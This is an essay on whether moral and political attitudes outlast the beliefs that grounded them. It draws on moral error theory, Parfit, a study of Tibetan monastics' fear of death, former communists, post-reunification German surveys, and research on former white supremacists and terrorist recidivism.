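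Being reminded of moral truth therefore seemed to make people more generous, but being told that there is none did not make them less generous. Neither question probably changed anyone's beliefs. On the street, all but one person agreed with whichever question they heard. Since both groups came from the same crowd, many people would presumably have agreed with both questions, although the two are hard to reconcile. People whose views about moral truth are that loose have little firm belief for a stranger's question to weaken.

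Rai and Holyoak's 2013 experiments on relativism, the view that what is right depends on one's culture, seem more worrying. According to *Empirical research on folk moral objectivism*, a review of research on whether ordinary people believe in objective moral truth, participants were less likely to cheat in a lottery and less willing to steal after thinking about objective morality than after thinking about subjective morality. O'Boyle explains that the relativist text in the cheating experiment defended a controversial cultural practice. Besides any doubt it casts on moral truth, such a text gives readers an example of someone excusing what they consider wrong, which might loosen their standards even if they still believed in moral facts.

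Neither Young and Durwin's street experiment nor Rai and Holyoak's cheating experiment has a well-known direct replication by another laboratory. To support their explanation, Young and Durwin cite a 2008 study by Mazar, Amir and Ariely, which reported that people cheated less after trying to recall the Ten Commandments. Verschuere (2018), in *Do Moral Reminders Reduce Cheating?*, reports that the reminder did not reduce cheating when 25 laboratories repeated that experiment.

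### Living without moral truth

A few philosophers have given up belief in moral truth. Moral error theorists hold that statements such as "stealing is wrong" are assertions about objective moral facts, and that all of them are false because there are no such facts. J. L. Mackie gave the best-known defence of this view in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977). An error theorist cannot say that people morally ought to keep or stop using moral language, but she can ask which choice would best serve what people already want, such as safety, friendship and peace.

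Richard Garner recommends abolishing moral talk. He thinks belief in objective right and wrong makes conflicts worse, because people on each side see the other as evil and compromise as a betrayal. Without this belief, they could discuss what they want and what would happen if they got it. Garner expects kindness to survive, since people feel compassion without consulting a moral theory. *Empirical research on folk moral objectivism* gives his claim about conflict some support, citing studies in which people who saw a moral issue as objective were less tolerant of those who disagreed.

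The main objection to abolition is that moral language is useful. Someone tempted to cheat can settle the matter by thinking "that would be wrong", but not by thinking "I would rather not". Groups also rely on shared condemnation to keep their members honest. Garner would have to show that other ways of talking can do the same.

Richard Joyce proposes keeping morality as a useful fiction. He compares it to someone trying to get fit who tells himself that he must do fifty sit-ups. He knows that forty-nine would do almost as much good, but if he allows himself exceptions he will soon stop exercising. In the same way, an error theorist could think "I must not steal" in everyday life without believing it, and admit when discussing philosophy that this is a pretence. But the pretence may fail when it is most needed, because a man who is about to steal a large sum has a strong incentive to remember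 that he is only pretending the rule is true.

Jonas Olson thinks error theorists should go on having moral beliefs. They can accept when doing philosophy that nothing is morally wrong, and in daily life let themselves believe that cruelty is wrong, as nearly everyone does anyway. Real beliefs should help people resist temptation better than pretended ones. The objection is that this asks people to keep beliefs they have judged false, which seems irrational. It may also be unstable, since hard moral decisions make people reflect, which can remind them that they think these beliefs are false.

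Which policy works best depends on psychological facts that nobody has tested directly. Young and Durwin mention researchers who observed the behaviour of ethicists with different views about moral truth and suggested that these views may not affect it. If so, philosophers already do what Olson proposes, which is to keep their theory separate from their lives. This separation protects morality from the theory that nothing is wrong, but it also limits any theory that is supposed to make people better.

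### Parfit's glass tunnel

The philosopher Derek Parfit thought his theory of personal identity had made him a better person. He argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that no soul or other deep fact makes someone the same person throughout life. Only memories, intentions and character traits link a person's experiences at different times, and these links can be stronger or weaker. He wrote that when he had believed in something deeper, his life had seemed like a glass tunnel through which he was moving faster every year, with darkness at the end. When he changed his view, the walls disappeared. Other people seemed closer, he cared more about their lives and less about the rest of his own, and his death seemed less bad.

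Parfit's account describes what happened to one person, and he hoped that others would accept his theory. He also admitted that the theory was very hard to believe, even after reviewing the arguments for it. *Grief and the inconsolation of philosophy* points out that whether such a view consoles people is an empirical question.

Some experiments suggest that Parfit's experience was not unique. Shaun Nichols and two colleagues reported in 2013 that people who expected to change more over time gave more to charity. But the participants had thought only briefly about how the self changes. A better test would involve people who had studied the doctrine for years.

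### Buddhist monastics and the fear of death

Buddhist philosophers have denied the existence of a lasting self for over two thousand years. Like Parfit, they expect people who overcome their attachment to such a self to fear death less and care more about others. *On the effectiveness of Buddhist view of life and death* explains that, in Buddhist teaching, this attachment causes intense fear as death approaches.

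Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues (2018), in *Death and the Self*, tested this promise among Tibetan Buddhists from monasteries in two places in India. They compared the monastics with lay Tibetans, Bhutanese Buddhists, Hindus from around Varanasi, and Christian and nonreligious Americans. They also asked 30 senior Buddhist scholars how a good Buddhist should answer some of the questions.

In the first part of the study, 520 people rated how similar they expected to be to their present selves in a week, a year and five years, from 0 (completely different) to 100 (exactly the same). Averaged over the three periods, Americans scored 79, Hindus 57, lay Tibetans 49 and monastics 6. The monastics also firmly rejected the idea of an unchanging core self. When asked what reassured them about death, 95% of them ticked the statement that no self stays the same across time, compared with 45% of lay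 Tibetans and none of the American Christians.

Nichols and his colleagues then measured fear of death in 1,585 people with a questionnaire. Four of its items concern the fear of self-annihilation, which the doctrine should remove. One example is whether dying within a year is frightening because of "the loss and destruction of the self".

The last task measured generosity. Participants imagined that they had six months to live and could either take a single dose of medicine, which would give them six more months, or let a stranger with the same disease have it. They made this choice ten times, as the stranger's gain rose from a month or less to more than five years. The researchers gave this task to 1,181 people, none of them lay Buddhists.

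| Group | Belief in a core self (1–7) | Fear of self-annihilation (1–7) | Always kept the medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tibetan monastics | 1.71 | 5.74 | 72% |
| Lay Tibetans | 3.11 | 3.04 | Not tested |
| Bhutanese Buddhists | 2.99 | 3.63 | Not tested |
| Hindus | 5.38 | 3.27 | 34% |
| American Christians | 5.45 (all Americans) | 3.11 | 26% |
| Nonreligious Americans | 5.45 (all Americans) | 3.33 | 31% |
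| How a good Buddhist should answer | 1.53 | 2.23 | Not tested |

The monastics feared self-annihilation far more than any other group did. In the medicine task, most of them would have kept six extra months of life for themselves even if a stranger could have had more than five extra years, and they favoured themselves by about one standard deviation more than each comparison group. Their overall fear of death was not unusual, because the questionnaire also covers other worries, such as the effect on one's family and punishment after death.

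### Do the answers mean what they seem to mean?

The fear questionnaire ran from 1 for "totally correct" to 7 for "totally incorrect", and the researchers reversed the scores afterwards. On the questions about a core self, high numbers meant agreement. If the monastics read the fear scale backwards, their true average would be 2.26, almost exactly what the scholars prescribed. There is no direct evidence that they did, and the lay Tibetans' answers were unremarkable. The medicine task, which did not use this scale, also fits the published result. Still, the study should be repeated with a differently worded scale to test this possibility.

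Nichols and colleagues consider other explanations. The monastics might have been more honest about what they would do with the medicine, but that would mean all three comparison groups were less honest. The monastics might also have thought that a monk's life benefits the world more than a stranger's. Offering the medicine to another Buddhist, or measuring a real sacrifice, would help test this. Weaker belief in an afterlife can't explain the monastics' fear, since they believed in one as much as the other religious groups did.

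Tibetan Buddhism may encourage a certain fear of death. *Death and Happiness*, a study of Tibetan Buddhist practices around dying, argues that practitioners fear death because they understand it intimately, and that they use this fear to overcome attachment. A monk who often contemplates death may be more afraid of it than a layman who avoids the subject. But the scholars thought that a good Buddhist should have very little fear of self-annihilation, so in their view this fear is at most a stage that practitioners pass through.

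The monastics also lived differently from lay Tibetans, and some may have entered monastic life because they worried about death. The study therefore cannot show that the doctrine made them more afraid or more selfish. It does show that people can affirm the doctrine, and say it comforts them, without having the attitudes it is supposed to produce. The results come from one team and one Buddhist tradition.

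### Affirming a doctrine and feeling it

Nichols and his colleagues do not think the monastics were insincere. They suggest that the doctrine cannot dislodge the sense of self that comes from memory. When people remember a first kiss, it seems to have happened to them, however much they have changed since. Even revered Tibetan teachers write this way. In *The Life of Milarepa*, the narrator returns home, finds his mother's bones and is overcome with grief, and he does not describe this as something that happened to a different person.

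This could explain why the monastics did not fear death less than other people, but not why they feared it more. To explain the greater fear, Nichols and colleagues suggest that the doctrine may undermine the idea that a self survives from one life to the next, because memory does not support that idea. A monk would then still feel that he has a self, but would expect death to destroy it, while Christians and Hindus expect theirs to survive. However, the researchers proposed this explanation after seeing the results. Lay Tibetans and Bhutanese also tended to reject a core self, and they were no more afraid of death than Christians were.

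Some of the monastics' answers look more like statements of doctrine than descriptions of themselves. Every one of them gave a score of 0 when asked how similar their personality, likes, dislikes, values and ambitions would be in five years. It is hard to believe that a monk expects all of these to change completely in that time. He may sincerely believe that 0 is the right answer and still plan for his old age as other people do.

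Buddhist philosophers anticipated this gap. In their view, argument can remove the belief in a self that people learn from philosophy or religion, but only prolonged meditation can remove the innate sense of self. None of the participants were long-term meditators. If experienced meditators feared death less than monastics who affirm the same doctrine, that would suggest practice changes attitudes more than belief does. *Ego, Egoism and the Impact of Religion on Ethical Experience* (Garfield, 2014) had already compared the effects of a Buddhist upbringing with what Buddhist texts predict, and found that the effects were often significant but "not always expected".

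Parfit was not a meditator either, but he spent years thinking about personal identity and reached his view by giving up an earlier one, whereas the monastics learned theirs in training. Either difference might explain why he reported relief and they reported fear, or he may have been wrong about how much he had changed. Unlike the monastics, he did not have to choose between six months of his own life and five years of a stranger's.

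If people can sincerely believe a doctrine without becoming less fearful or selfish, they may also sincerely give one up without losing their old attitudes. A woman who no longer believes in hell may still fear it, and she may still feel that stealing is forbidden after concluding that nobody forbids it.

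## Former communists

Leaving a Communist party usually meant giving up a belief about the direction of history. Karl Marx had argued that capitalism produces the working class that will overthrow it, and that a classless society will eventually follow. Communist parties claimed to understand this process and to lead it. Members who believed them had a reason to fight poverty, but also to lie, inform on friends and excuse executions if that brought the classless society closer. Someone who lost the belief might stop obeying the party and still care about the poor.

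### Six writers who left

*The God That Failed* (1949), edited by the British Labour politician Richard Crossman, collects essays by six writers who made this break. The Helen Suzman Foundation's piece of the same title explains that three of them, the "initiates", had belonged to Communist parties for some time. They were the Hungarian-born journalist and novelist Arthur Koestler, the Italian novelist Ignazio Silone and the Black American novelist Richard Wright. The other three, the "worshipers from afar", had never joined or had joined only briefly. They were the French novelist André Gide, the American journalist Louis Fischer and the English poet Stephen Spender.

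In a hostile review of *The God That Failed*, a collection of essays by former communists, Deutscher (1950) wrote that nearly all such converts had turned to communism for similar reasons. They had seen or suffered injustice, they felt insecure in a time of economic slumps, and they wanted a great ideal or a reliable guide to modern society. If he is right, their anger at injustice came before their belief in the Marxist theory of history, and could outlast it.

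Silone's essay describes a moral commitment that outlasted his trust in the Communist movement. He grew up among poor peasants in the mountains of Abruzzo, and he recalls that a local landowner set his dog on a seamstress, who took him to court and lost. Silone joined the Italian Communist Party when it was founded in 1921. He lost his trust in the movement in Moscow in 1927, when leaders of the Communist International, which directed Communist parties worldwide, asked delegates to condemn a document by Leon Trotsky that they had not been allowed to read. Silone refused, and the party expelled him in 1931. He went on writing novels about poor peasants. At the end of the essay, he declares that his faith in socialism is more alive than ever. He expects socialist theories to come and go but considers socialist values permanent.

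Koestler joined the German Communist Party in 1931. He recalled that only an occasional fear of losing faith again disturbed a convert's peace of mind. In 1937 Franco's forces imprisoned him in Spain, where he expected to be shot, and he came out convinced that nobody may treat people as units in a political calculation. Soviet police were meanwhile arresting his friends. He resigned from the party in 1938, but kept some loyalty to the Soviet Union until Stalin's pact with Hitler in August 1939. After that he became one of the best-known anti-communists in Europe. He told British anti-communists that former party members were "the only people on your side who know what it’s all about".

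Koestler completely reversed his view of the Soviet Union but kept some of his earlier convictions. In the 1950s he helped lead the campaign to abolish hanging in Britain, applying to a democratic state what he had concluded in a Spanish prison cell. He had dropped the rule that a good enough end justifies any means, which he had accepted only because he thought he knew where history was going.

Wright hoped that communism would unite oppressed people of every race and country. He became disillusioned when party officials in Chicago tried to direct his writing, distrusted him as an intellectual, and put a comrade on trial in front of fellow members until the man confessed. Wright left the party and continued to write against racism. Fischer, who had reported from Moscow for years, took longer to break with communism. He called the moment when a supporter decides to oppose communism openly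 a "Kronstadt", after the naval base where the Bolsheviks crushed a revolt in 1921. His own Kronstadt was the Soviet pact with Hitler. He then called for a "double rejection" of communism and capitalism, and came to admire Gandhi.

Silone and Wright, who both grew up poor, are the clearest cases of a commitment that survived. This fits Bayle's view that upbringing and experience hold people to their values more than principles do. But four lives are too few to establish it, and others who grew up poor may have left the party and stopped caring about politics.

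### Whittaker Chambers

According to a Commonweal article about the philosopher Hannah Arendt, Whittaker Chambers spied for Soviet military intelligence in the 1930s and built a ring of informants among journalists and American officials. He broke with communism in 1938 and adopted another creed. He later testified against Alger Hiss, a former State Department official.

In his autobiography, *Witness* (1952), Chambers traces his doubts to a morning when he was watching his small daughter eat. He noticed her ear and thought that something so intricate could not have arisen by chance. He came to believe in God, and to see the conflict between communism and the West as one between faith in man and faith in God. He insisted that this conflict could not be won, or even understood, "except in terms of total sacrifice". Chambers had once given the party the same total devotion, and he still demanded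 it after his beliefs changed. Silone, by contrast, had given up the party's discipline but kept his sympathies.

### Old habits, new enemies

Deutscher thought most former communists resembled Chambers more than Silone. In his account, nearly all of them begin by defending communism against the party's bureaucrats. Later they decide that communism itself is the evil, and many become defenders of capitalism. Deutscher was a former communist himself, expelled from the Polish party in 1932, but he remained a Marxist, so he had his own reasons to dislike people who gave up Marxism altogether.

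Deutscher's main charge against the former communist who becomes an anti-communist is that he changes sides without changing how he thinks. Deutscher calls him "an inverted Stalinist." As a communist he saw no difference between social democrats and fascists, and now he sees none between communists and Nazis. He used to believe that the party could not be wrong, and now he believes that he himself cannot be. Deutscher compares him to the English poets who welcomed the French Revolution and later feared its influence everywhere. Coleridge even denounced a bill against cruelty to animals as Jacobin law-making.

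Arendt made a related argument in "The Ex-Communists", an essay published in Commonweal in March 1953, at the height of Senator McCarthy's campaign against suspected communists. She distinguished former communists, for whom the party is just part of their past, from ex-communists, who still put communism at the centre of their lives. As Commonweal summarises her essay, ex-communists see a world-historical battle between good and evil, treat anyone who disagrees as an enemy or a dupe, regard informing as a duty, and believe that they are making history. Arendt described their reasoning as "One cannot fight a dragon, we are told, without becoming a dragon", and feared that they would bring police methods into a free society.

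Koestler fits these descriptions better than the other five contributors, partly by his own account. He wrote that people who have lived through the great illusion either take up "a new addiction of the opposite type" or suffer from a lifelong hangover. Silone fits them badly. He observed that unconditional opposition had led many ex-communists far from where they began, some as far as fascism, and he still called Italy before Mussolini "pseudo-democratic". He once joked to the Italian Communist leader Palmiro Togliatti that the final struggle would be between the communists and the ex-communists, which Chambers wrote in almost the same words as a serious prophecy.

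Deutscher discounts most of the evidence that could refute his charge that former communists abandon their ideals. When Fischer rejects capitalism as well as communism, Deutscher calls this a feeble face-saving formula. When Koestler blames a "polluted civilization" for corrupting its own revolutions, Deutscher wonders whether Koestler is only being clever. If he treats criticism of capitalism as insincere and the lack of it as a sign that the writer has changed sides, hardly any memoir could count as evidence that a former communist kept his old ideals.

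Arendt's portrait also fits Chambers imperfectly. He thought in terms of two camps and total sacrifice, but he did not think history was on his side. He wrote that when he left the party, he told his wife they were leaving the winning side for the losing one. His informing is harder to judge. Arendt's husband, Heinrich Blücher, who had been a Marxist, thought Chambers's allegations were correct and that he had no choice but to make them. Reporting a spy to the government is different from reporting a neighbour for his opinions, even if both involve naming names. Baehr (2014), in *The informers*, finds Arendt's distinction between the two kinds of ex-member problematic, and points out that she never made clear when, if ever, informing on fellow citizens is justified. Silone is also hard to place in either group, because he kept writing about communism, so it was more than a fact about his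 past, yet he did not divide the world into two camps.

Even where the portraits are accurate, the party may not have produced the habits. Someone who wants a cause that explains everything may be drawn to communism at 25 and to a crusade against it at 45.

### What the memoirs leave out

The contributors to *The God That Failed* were professional writers who chose to publish, and Crossman, its editor, wanted accounts of disillusionment. People who left the party quietly and took up other interests, whom Arendt would call former communists, rarely wrote books about it. We therefore cannot tell from the memoirs whether Koestler or Silone was more typical. Deutscher adds that most of the contributors, though not Silone, had known only the literary fringe of the movement.

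The writers also describe their earlier selves from memory. Koestler admitted that he had tried and failed to recapture how party life felt at the time, because "irony, anger, and shame kept intruding". A writer who is ashamed of his past may make his old beliefs look more foolish than they were, and so exaggerate how much he has changed, while one who is proud of his consistency may exaggerate how much he has kept.

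In the 1990s, the historians Dario Biocca and Mauro Canali found documents which, they argued, show that Silone had informed on his comrades to the Fascist police in the 1920s. Other historians dispute this. If he did, his memoir's account of why he broke with the party leaves out an important part of the story. His later novels and politics are better evidence that he continued to care about the poor, because they do not depend on his memory.

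### East Germans after reunification

Most people who lived under communism never wrote a memoir, and many had never chosen to be communists. When the governments of Eastern Europe fell in 1989 and 1990, the official belief about history lost its authority for everybody at once. Surveys can show what happened to the attitudes that belief was supposed to support.

Germany is especially useful for studying this question because the line that divided it after 1945 depended mainly on Allied bargaining and where the armies stood at the end of the war. In *Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2006) used a large household survey to compare people who had lived in East and West Germany before reunification in 1990. In 1997 and 2002, the survey asked who should be responsible for the financial security of families and of people who are unemployed, sick, old or in need of care. Respondents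 could choose anything from "only the state" to "only private forces". Forty-five years of dictatorship might have turned East Germans against the state or taught them to rely on it.

In 1997, East Germans were between 14.5 and 17 percentage points more likely than comparable West Germans to want the state to take all or most of the responsibility. The gap was widest among people born in or before 1930, at 21 to 49 points depending on the question. It was only 3 to 11 points among those born after 1975, who had been children under communism.

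East Germans had a practical reason to favour state support, since they were poorer and received large transfers from the West. On average, these transfers explained about a quarter of the gap. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln attribute the rest to the effect of communism on people's preferences.

By 2002, the gap between East and West Germans' views had narrowed by 2.3 to 6.9 points. At that pace, it would close about 20 to 40 years after reunification. The article's published version (2007) likewise estimates that convergence would take one to two generations. About two-thirds of the change came from individuals changing their minds, and the rest from younger people replacing older ones.

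The forecast was too optimistic. When the survey repeated the questions in 2017, East Germans still favoured state provision more than West Germans did. For example, 48% of them thought the state should be responsible for the financial security of families, compared with 35% of West Germans. On support for the sick, the gap was 9.8 points after controlling for income, age and other differences, only 1.5 points smaller than 15 years earlier. At that pace, it would take

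$$\frac{9.8}{1.5} \times 15 = 98$$

more years to close. Individuals had almost stopped converging after 2002, so most of the remaining change came from one generation replacing another. Even that may be slow. Among Germans born in the 1990s, those with at least one East German parent were more in favour of state support for families and the old than those without, though they had never lived under communism. Being born in the East made no clear difference once researchers took the parents into account. Parents seem to have passed on the preference without the system that had produced it.

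East and West Germans may also have differed before 1945, or become different because of who left. Around three million people moved from East to West before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and those who disliked state control may have been the most likely to go. Sascha Becker and two colleagues therefore recommend reading research on the lasting effects of communism in Germany more cautiously. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln argue that a gap caused only by migration would not shrink as individuals grew older, as this one did between 1997 and 2002. This argument applies only to the part of the gap that closed. Migration could also help explain the wide gap among the old, who could have left as adults before 1961. But East Germans born between 1946 and 1960 were children or adolescents when the Wall went up, and they too differed more from West Germans than younger East Germans did. Migration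 is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### Other communist countries

In *Communist socialization and post-communist economic and political attitudes* (2014), the political scientists Grigore Pop-Eleches and Joshua Tucker counted how many years each person in surveys from 14 countries had lived under communism since the age of six. People with more of these years should be more opposed to democracy and markets if communism had indoctrinated them, and less opposed if it had provoked resistance. Because communism began at different times in different countries, the researchers could partly separate the effect of these years from the effect of age. On the whole, people who had lived longer under communism were more opposed to both democracy and capitalism.

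Their book *Communism's Shadow* (2017) also covers social welfare and the equality of men and women. In *The effects of living through communism* (2018), an interview with the Berlin research institute ZOiS, they distinguish the effect of having lived through communism from that of living in a country that used to be communist. Attitudes were similar in countries where the economy collapsed in the 1990s and in those where it did fairly well, which suggests that having lived through communism does more to explain people's dislike of markets than the economic collapse does.

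In *Communist Legacies and Left-Authoritarianism*, Pop-Eleches and Tucker (2019) followed this up with 157 surveys from 88 countries. People in formerly communist countries placed themselves further to the left than people elsewhere, but only if they gave democracy little support. The longer someone had lived under communism, the more likely they were to combine left-wing views with doubts about democracy. The effect was weaker among people who attended religious services, particularly Catholic ones. Churches may have given them another source of moral teaching, or those who dared to attend may already have been harder to persuade.

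### The doctrine and the preferences

A person can want the state to look after the sick without believing that history leads to a classless society, and not everyone under communism believed that it does. Pop-Eleches and Tucker describe a late phase of communism (1961 to 1989 in Hungary) when true believers were rare and most party members had joined for their careers. A Hungarian who had never taken the doctrine seriously did not lose a grounding belief when it collapsed.

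German data support this separation. East Germans were 11 points more likely than West Germans to say that social conditions determine their possibilities in life, an idea central to Marxism. But when Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln compared people who gave the same answer, the gap between East and West in support for state provision was only slightly smaller. A single vague statement is a poor measure of Marxist belief. Stronger evidence comes from East Germans who later said that they had joined the protests or opposition movements of 1989 and 1990, which helped bring down the regime. In 1997, they too favoured state provision more than West Germans did on four of the five questions.

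The exception that Pop-Eleches and Tucker found supports the same conclusion. Communist governments proclaimed the equality of women, yet people who had lived under them were no more in favour of it than people elsewhere. Those who experienced communism as adolescents were more supportive, but those who experienced it as adults were less so. Tucker suggests that pupils saw the doctrine put into practice at school, because girls did gain access to education. Adults lived in societies where men still held political power and family life remained traditional. If this is right, people's preferences reflected what they were used to more than what the party had taught them.

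People's conduct does not match these preferences very well. The economists Axel Ockenfels and Joachim Weimann had East and West Germans play an anonymous game in groups of three, and East Germans showed less solidarity with the other players. In later experiments with students, they and two colleagues found no sign that the gap had narrowed. *Associated with the Past?* (Pop-Eleches and Tucker, 2013) describes a large and lasting deficit in civic participation across formerly communist countries. People who expect the state to care for strangers may feel less need to do it themselves. They may also have learned to avoid organisations in the decades when the party ran nearly all of them.

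## People who leave violent extremist groups

People who leave white supremacist groups often keep a hatred they would like to lose. They no longer believe that other races threaten their own, but a song or an argument in a restaurant can bring the hatred back. Silone, by contrast, was glad to have kept his concern for the poor when he left the Communist Party.

### Leaving the group and leaving the belief

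The psychologist John Horgan distinguishes disengagement from deradicalisation. According to a Wilson Center report of one of his talks, disengagement is a change in behaviour, and usually means that someone stops taking part in a violent group. Deradicalisation means giving up the beliefs behind the violence. Horgan (2008) argued that people who leave terrorism have rarely been deradicalised, and don't need to be.

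Many people leave violent extremist groups but keep their beliefs. According to Pacific Standard's *What We Can Learn From People Who Have Left White Supremacy Groups*, plenty of the former members interviewed by the sociologist Pete Simi had left because they disliked their particular organisation, and were still racists. Peace Science Digest's *Reasons for Leaving Terrorist Organizations* summarises a study of 87 autobiographies by members of terrorist groups, published between 1912 and 2011. Those who chose to leave also mostly did so for reasons other than ideology, such as burnout or disillusionment with the group's strategy, its leaders, other members or their daily tasks. Loss of faith in the ideology played a role in 29% of decisions to leave. Two of the researchers, Altier and Boyle, put the figure at 16% in *The London Bridge knife attacker was a bad risk for release*, perhaps because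 they were counting only cases where it was a main reason.

Some members also stay after they stop believing, though this is hard to document because they have good reason to hide it. CREST's *A systematic review of post-2017 research on disengagement and deradicalisation* concludes that disagreeing with a group's ideology is not enough to make people leave, and that they also need a safe and permanent way out, offered by someone they trust. Altier and Boyle report from their interviews that other members only pretended to believe, because they wanted friendship, money, notoriety or excitement. The ideology did not ground these members' commitment, so refuting it would not give them a reason to stop.

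### Eighty-nine former white supremacists

For *Addicted to Hate* (2017), Simi, Blee and colleagues interviewed 68 men and 21 women who had left the Ku Klux Klan, neo-Nazi groups, racist skinhead gangs or Christian Identity, a racist religious movement. They had spent between 3 and 21 years in the white supremacist movement, and 69 reported a history of violence. All had given up the movement's beliefs, and none still identified with it. One had married a Black woman, and others had changed their lives just as much.

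Nobody keeps a list of former white supremacists, and many hide their past from employers and neighbours. The researchers therefore asked each interviewee to introduce them to others, starting with several unconnected people so that few participants would know one another. The interviews lasted from four to more than eight hours, beginning with childhood and moving on to how the person had joined, lived in and left the movement. The researchers then read nearly 11,000 pages of transcripts line by line and identified recurring themes.

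Leaving was very difficult for 74 of the 89, and 62 described some kind of relapse or urges to return to hate. The old reactions often passed quickly. Teddy, a former skinhead, said he still got goose bumps when he saw a swastika in the background of a war film. Alicia had not listened to white power music for years, but snippets of the songs still came into her head. Brent, whose wife is Black, rejected the lyrics but could not stop listening to the music.

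Other interviewees acted on these feelings. When a fast-food restaurant got Bonnie's order wrong, she quarrelled with a worker she took to be Mexican, insulted her, shouted "White power" and gave a Nazi salute on her way out. She was deeply ashamed afterwards. Jackson had left the movement more than 15 years earlier and become involved in civil rights activism. When he heard that his daughter was seeing a Latino man, he shouted at her about bloodlines until she cried. About half an hour later, he realised what he had done and called his own thinking "ignorant".

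### The comparison with addiction

Thirty-five of the interviewees explicitly described hate as an addiction. Simi and colleagues take the comparison seriously because former members, like addicts, have unwanted urges that their surroundings trigger, feel they have lost control, and relapse despite knowing the harm. They explain the likeness by distinguishing automatic from deliberate thinking, and emotional from calm thinking. Members of these groups spend years with the same friends, music, salutes and enemies, until hatred becomes an automatic and emotional response. Because that response never depended on deliberation, deliberately rejecting the ideology does not remove it.

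The researchers do not propose hate as a new medical diagnosis. They also think it misleading to ask whether the addiction is real or only a figure of speech, since doctors diagnose addiction partly by asking patients about their urges. But doctors can also observe withdrawal symptoms and measure how much of a drug someone takes. The study measured nothing in anyone's body or brain, so even Teddy's goose bumps are self-reported. An ordinary habit, learned over years and set off by familiar cues, would explain most of these stories equally well.

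A critic could also doubt the stories themselves. Carter, who had lived on a paramilitary group's compound, said he took less than two years to learn to hate and nine years to unlearn it. He gave the interview in 2012, about twenty years after he thought he had finished, and people reconstruct memories each time they recall them. Calling hate an addiction also makes a person seem less responsible for what he did. Simi and his colleagues acknowledge both problems. Some of their first contacts were former extremists who write books or give lectures, and they may have told their stories many times and learned which version audiences like.

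A former neo-Nazi who wants to look reformed could just as easily say that he is cured, and Bonnie gained nothing by describing her outburst. The way the researchers found people is a more serious problem, because someone who left easily and forgot about the movement is hard to trace. The share who struggled (83%) is therefore probably too high for leavers in general. The researchers also didn't interview a comparison group. Plenty of people who never joined an extremist group get songs stuck in their heads, and some shout racist insults when they are angry. To find out how much of this the movement caused, one would have to ask the same questions of people from similar backgrounds who had never been members.

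Some interviewees may also have given up less of the ideology than they thought. Jackson's remark about bloodlines expresses a belief about race as well as a feeling. He may have rejected that belief when calm and still held it when angry.

### Persistence without approval

Bonnie no longer endorsed white supremacism, but she could still act on it when she was angry. Her case differs from religious residue, because former believers who score high on loyalty at least say they value it.

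These cases weaken the argument that a moral reaction must rest on something sound if it outlasts the beliefs that justified it. A man who has lost his faith and still recoils from theft might conclude on these grounds that his honesty never needed God. But Jackson's anger at his daughter also outlasted the beliefs that used to justify it, and nobody would take that as a point in its favour. Long training can produce a lasting reaction whatever its content, as Bayle's account of custom and habit implies. On reflection, the first man can find a reason to keep his reaction, for example that theft hurts people, whereas Jackson looked for a reason to keep his and found none.

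When Jackson changed his mind, he also reasoned his way past a strong intuition, which Haidt considered rare, although his daughter's tears helped him do it.

### How many return to violence

The most important question for public safety is whether people who leave terrorism return to it. Published estimates of the share who do range from about 1% to more than 60%.

The highest rates of return to terrorism come from studies like Altier, Boyle and Horgan's *Returning to the Fight* (2021), which used a collection of autobiographies to identify 185 periods of involvement in more than 70 groups. People returned to terrorism after 64% of the periods that ended in prison and 58% of those that ended when the person chose to leave.

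Studies of court records find far lower rates. *Recidivism After Terrorism Convictions in Belgium* (Vande Velde and Mine, 2026) followed 407 people convicted of terrorism in Belgium since 2006. *The Terrorism Recidivism Study (TRS)* (Hodwitz, 2021) followed 354 people released after terrorism-related convictions in the United States. *Risk and Rehabilitation* (Jensen, Doody and Akers, 2024) covered 1,803 people in the United States who had served a sentence for any kind of extremist crime, including many charged under ordinary criminal law.

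| Study | What counted as a return | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Altier, Boyle and Horgan | Renewed involvement after prison | 64% |
| Jensen and colleagues | Any new crime except traffic violations, or a serious breach of supervision | 18.1% |
| Jensen and colleagues | A new extremist crime | 13.0% |
| Hodwitz | Any new offence after release | 3.1% |
| Vande Velde and Mine | A new conviction for terrorism | 2.5% |

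The memoirs probably exaggerate, because someone who spent thirty years going in and out of an armed group is more likely to write a book than someone who left after a year. But this can hardly be the whole explanation. If the true rate were 5% and selection alone raised it to 64%, people who returned would have to be

$$\frac{0.64/0.36}{0.05/0.95} \approx 34$$

times as likely to publish a memoir as people who did not.

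Some of the remaining gap comes from differences in how studies define a return. A memoir can include involvement that the police never discovered, while court records include only people who were convicted again. In November 2019 Usman Khan, who had served a sentence for planning terrorist attacks, killed two people near London Bridge. Some had considered him a model of rehabilitation. Police shot him dead, so a study of reconvictions would count him as someone who never reoffended. Definitions can also make different results look alike. Vande Velde and Mine found that 18.7% of their sample had a new conviction of any kind, almost the same as the American 18.1%. But about half of the Belgian first reoffences were traffic violations, which the American study left out.

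Memoirs also cover most of a life, while many people in the court studies have had only a few years to reoffend, some of them spent in prison. None of the 80 Belgians convicted in 2022 or later had a new conviction by November 2024, mostly because courts work slowly. Among people the researchers had already followed until 2020, four more years of records raised the number of known reoffenders from 41 to 73. Vande Velde and Mine therefore treat their reoffending rates as lower bounds.

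Follow-up time may also help explain why two findings reported in *The Threat from Europe's Jihadi Prisoners and Prison Leavers* differ. Thomas Renard found that fewer than 5% of people convicted of terrorism in Belgium between 1990 and 2019 had returned to it. A Paris research centre found that 60% of those who left France to fight in Afghanistan, Bosnia or Iraq between 1986 and 2011 committed a new terrorist offence after coming back. By the time of the 2020 study, most of the French group had been back for well over a decade, and the war in Syria had given them another place to fight.

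Finally, the rate of reoffending varies by movement and by which authorities prosecuted the case. In the American data, 7.7% of jihadists reoffended in some way, compared with 18.9% of white supremacists and 44.2% of people who had committed anti-abortion crimes. The rate was 13.1% after federal prosecutions and 26.4% after state or local ones. Jensen and colleagues suggest that the federal system's greater resources for supervision may be one reason. If so, some people in the low-rate groups may still have wanted to return but lacked the opportunity.

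Most people convicted of terrorism probably do not go back to it within several years of their conviction, but the few who do are unusually dangerous. Hacker studied jihadist attacks in Europe between 2014 and 2022 and found that attacks by repeat offenders caused significantly more casualties.

### What loosens an unwanted commitment

Loss of belief explains few departures, but it seems to help people stay away. In the autobiographies, those who still held radical beliefs were more likely to return, as were those who kept in touch with associates involved in terrorism. But an author who went back may remember his convictions as firmer than they were, because firm convictions would explain his return.

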